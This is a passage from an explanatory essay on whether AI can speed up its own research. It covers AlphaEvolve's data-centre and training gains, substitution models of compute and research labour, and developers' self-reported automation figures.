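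One program that AlphaEvolve found assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and better assignments waste less of that capacity. Google had used the program for more than a year and said it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this part had taken only about a twentieth of the training time. Google reported that AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Google said such work had taken expert engineers weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

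Google can keep most of the value of these savings because it runs the programs on its own machines. Outsiders haven't checked the percentages, and Google has an interest in advertising both its models and its cloud services. But the gains are small enough to be plausible, and they came from software that skilled engineers had already worked on. Each gain is also limited, since a scheduler, for example, can't recover more capacity than is idle. AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score its attempts. Timing a calculation is easy, but testing an optimiser meant for the largest models takes much more computing, and a program often can't check whether a sentence is true.

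## Whether more spending on AI research keeps buying progress

Google used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to speed up the training of its Gemini models. A better AI system can help with the research that improves AI, whereas a new drug doesn't help chemists find the next one. An efficiency gain also lets a company run more copies of the system on the same chips. The reward for making AI more efficient therefore grows along with companies' ability to do it. In most other fields, research productivity has fallen for decades.

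Suppose a company keeps the same chips and the same human staff, and the first doubling of its AI's efficiency takes a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten take 6.5 years and progress keeps speeding up. If each takes 10% longer, the first ten take 16 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case self-sustaining acceleration. In the second case, more spending can still buy steady progress if the company keeps adding chips and researchers.

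### Research needs experiments

The main counter-argument is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its products, and the other 90% went to experiments. A million AI researchers might therefore produce many good ideas but have too few chips to test them.

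Economists often describe two inputs like these with the formula

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight of compute is α, and ρ describes how well one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they replace each other perfectly, and below zero they are complements.

Suppose K and L both equal 1 today and K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so R cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster research becomes when α is 0.5.

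| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour, so the first few years of AI assistance may not reveal which one is right.

The equal weights are also an assumption. The economist Parker Whitfill cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If a company divides its budget well, the weight of each input equals its share of spending, so α, the weight of compute, is about 0.59. The maximum speed-up then falls from 32 to 14 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 3.8 at ρ = −0.4.

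Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4, as a sign that a shortage of compute could soon stop any acceleration. Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Such studies typically cover about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Inputs also replace each other more easily in the long run, once people have reorganised their work. A factory may need decades for that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

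Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. If larger training runs made old innovations such as the transformer more valuable, measured progress could have stayed fast even while researchers tested fewer new ideas at full size.

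Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he invites sceptics to defend a lower limit. Forethought puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, in less than a year, better software could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

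### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well compute replaces labour in AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by spending a growing share of their budgets on compute, compute is replacing labour.

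In the first analysis, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with 2.58% more research compute per employee. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so extra AI researchers could speed up progress without limit even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Their second analysis counts experiments the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. The models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. The estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Even the top of the 95% range, about 0.7, implies a maximum speed-up of about sixfold.

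Each analysis has a serious weakness. Allowing for the size of training runs reversed the first result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right thing to count. The second depends on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly data on it, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies each company could always run the same number of full-size experiments, but the analysis needs that number to vary. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The whole dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

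A company could settle much of this by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute, then comparing their results, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Since this experiment would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

### How much of the next gain each gain pays for

Cunningham, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the paper with eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu. They avoid choosing a value for ρ by following an improvement round a loop:

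1. More efficient algorithms make models more capable.
2. More capable models add to the company's research effort.
3. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient.

Each step has an elasticity, and acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

For the first step, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling of training compute has gone with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. For the third, they take both efficiency and research effort to have grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of effort buys one doubling of efficiency. (By the same measure, each doubling of research on chips bought about five doublings of the number of transistors.)

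The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

Almost no direct evidence exists on this second step, so this estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Each doubling of efficiency would then provide a little over half of what the next one needs, and the company would have to supply the rest by adding chips, people or data.

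They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but that it seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research. If salaries make up 41% of research spending, as in OpenAI's 2024 figures, and ρ is 0, quadrupling labour multiplies research output by only about 1.8, or less than 4% per point.

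But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's author guessed, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% exceeds it. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 36%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

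Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. AI may speed up only some parts of model development, leaving the others as the bottleneck, and the parts it does speed up may be close to their natural limits.

Easy gains can run out quickly, as they did in a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task.

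In a second feedback loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and data. The calculation leaves this loop out because it works more slowly, but it strongly affects whether companies can keep buying progress. Outside investors rather than customers currently finance most of the AI laboratories' spending, so research depends heavily on what those investors expect AI to earn.

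### More tasks, or more work from each chip

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with each unit of compute. The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to measuring progress by a single number because that would imply that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

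A self-sustaining acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. When capability improves without efficiency, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the company gains no additional AI labour.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

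Tadepalli then expresses both kinds of progress on a scale where self-sustaining acceleration requires a score above 1. Capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't a 49% probability, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an acceleration, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

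Tadepalli's efficiency score could easily be much lower. His main source, *The Price of Progress*, implies that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls about 3.2-fold a year. If he had used only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on larger training runs, the score would have been about 0.1. The capability score relies on METR's tasks, which may not resemble the work inside an AI company. Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, so he can't use his model to answer the main counter-argument.

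Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers research of every kind. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its work between people and machines, and a parameter like ρ describes how badly a neglected task holds back the others. An earlier study he co-wrote found a median of about −1 for this parameter across hundreds of fields, but it compared the contributions of different people, not machines.

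At −1, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / [(1 − a)(1 − s)]²

where *s* is the share of spending that already goes on machines and *a* is the share of human tasks that they take over. Jones sets *s* at a third. The table assumes that machines become infinitely good at everything they do.

| Human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
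| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Automating more tasks therefore matters more than doing a few of them extremely well. Jones points out that his computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains where experiments take up much of the work, as in drug development. AI research falls between the two, because it produces software but spends heavily on experiments. Suppose AI did all of OpenAI's human research for free while experiments cost as much as before. Compute was 59% of the 2024 spending, so Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1/0.59², or about 2.9. With Davidson's lower limit for ρ, −0.2, the exponent rises from 2 to 6 and the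 maximum to about 24. The potential speed-up from cheap AI labour is therefore very uncertain, because nobody has measured ρ well.

### What AI developers report

Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. According to Tadepalli, they divided the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

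Claude still did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. Even if Claude were infinitely good at that 26% and needed no supervision, the maximum speed-up under Jones's formula would rise only from 2.25 to about 4.1. A company can therefore hand over a quarter of its research to AI without progressing many times faster.

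The other figures from developers, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, are also self-reported. Anthropic says that the code each engineer added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but longer code isn't necessarily more useful. It also compared its models' research decisions with people's, and found that Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reports a 100-fold increase in the compute it gives its coding tools, which doesn't measure what the tools achieve.

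People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has published a comparable trial inside a leading AI company.

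Capability scores provide an outside check on these reports. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored eight points higher in August 2025 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in February. By April 2026, an OpenAI model scored another nine points higher, but that gain took about eight months instead of six. If AI was already making researchers several times as productive by then, it hadn't visibly sped up how fast models improved. However, most of the increase in the work that Claude leads came later, and its effects may not show until companies release the resulting models.
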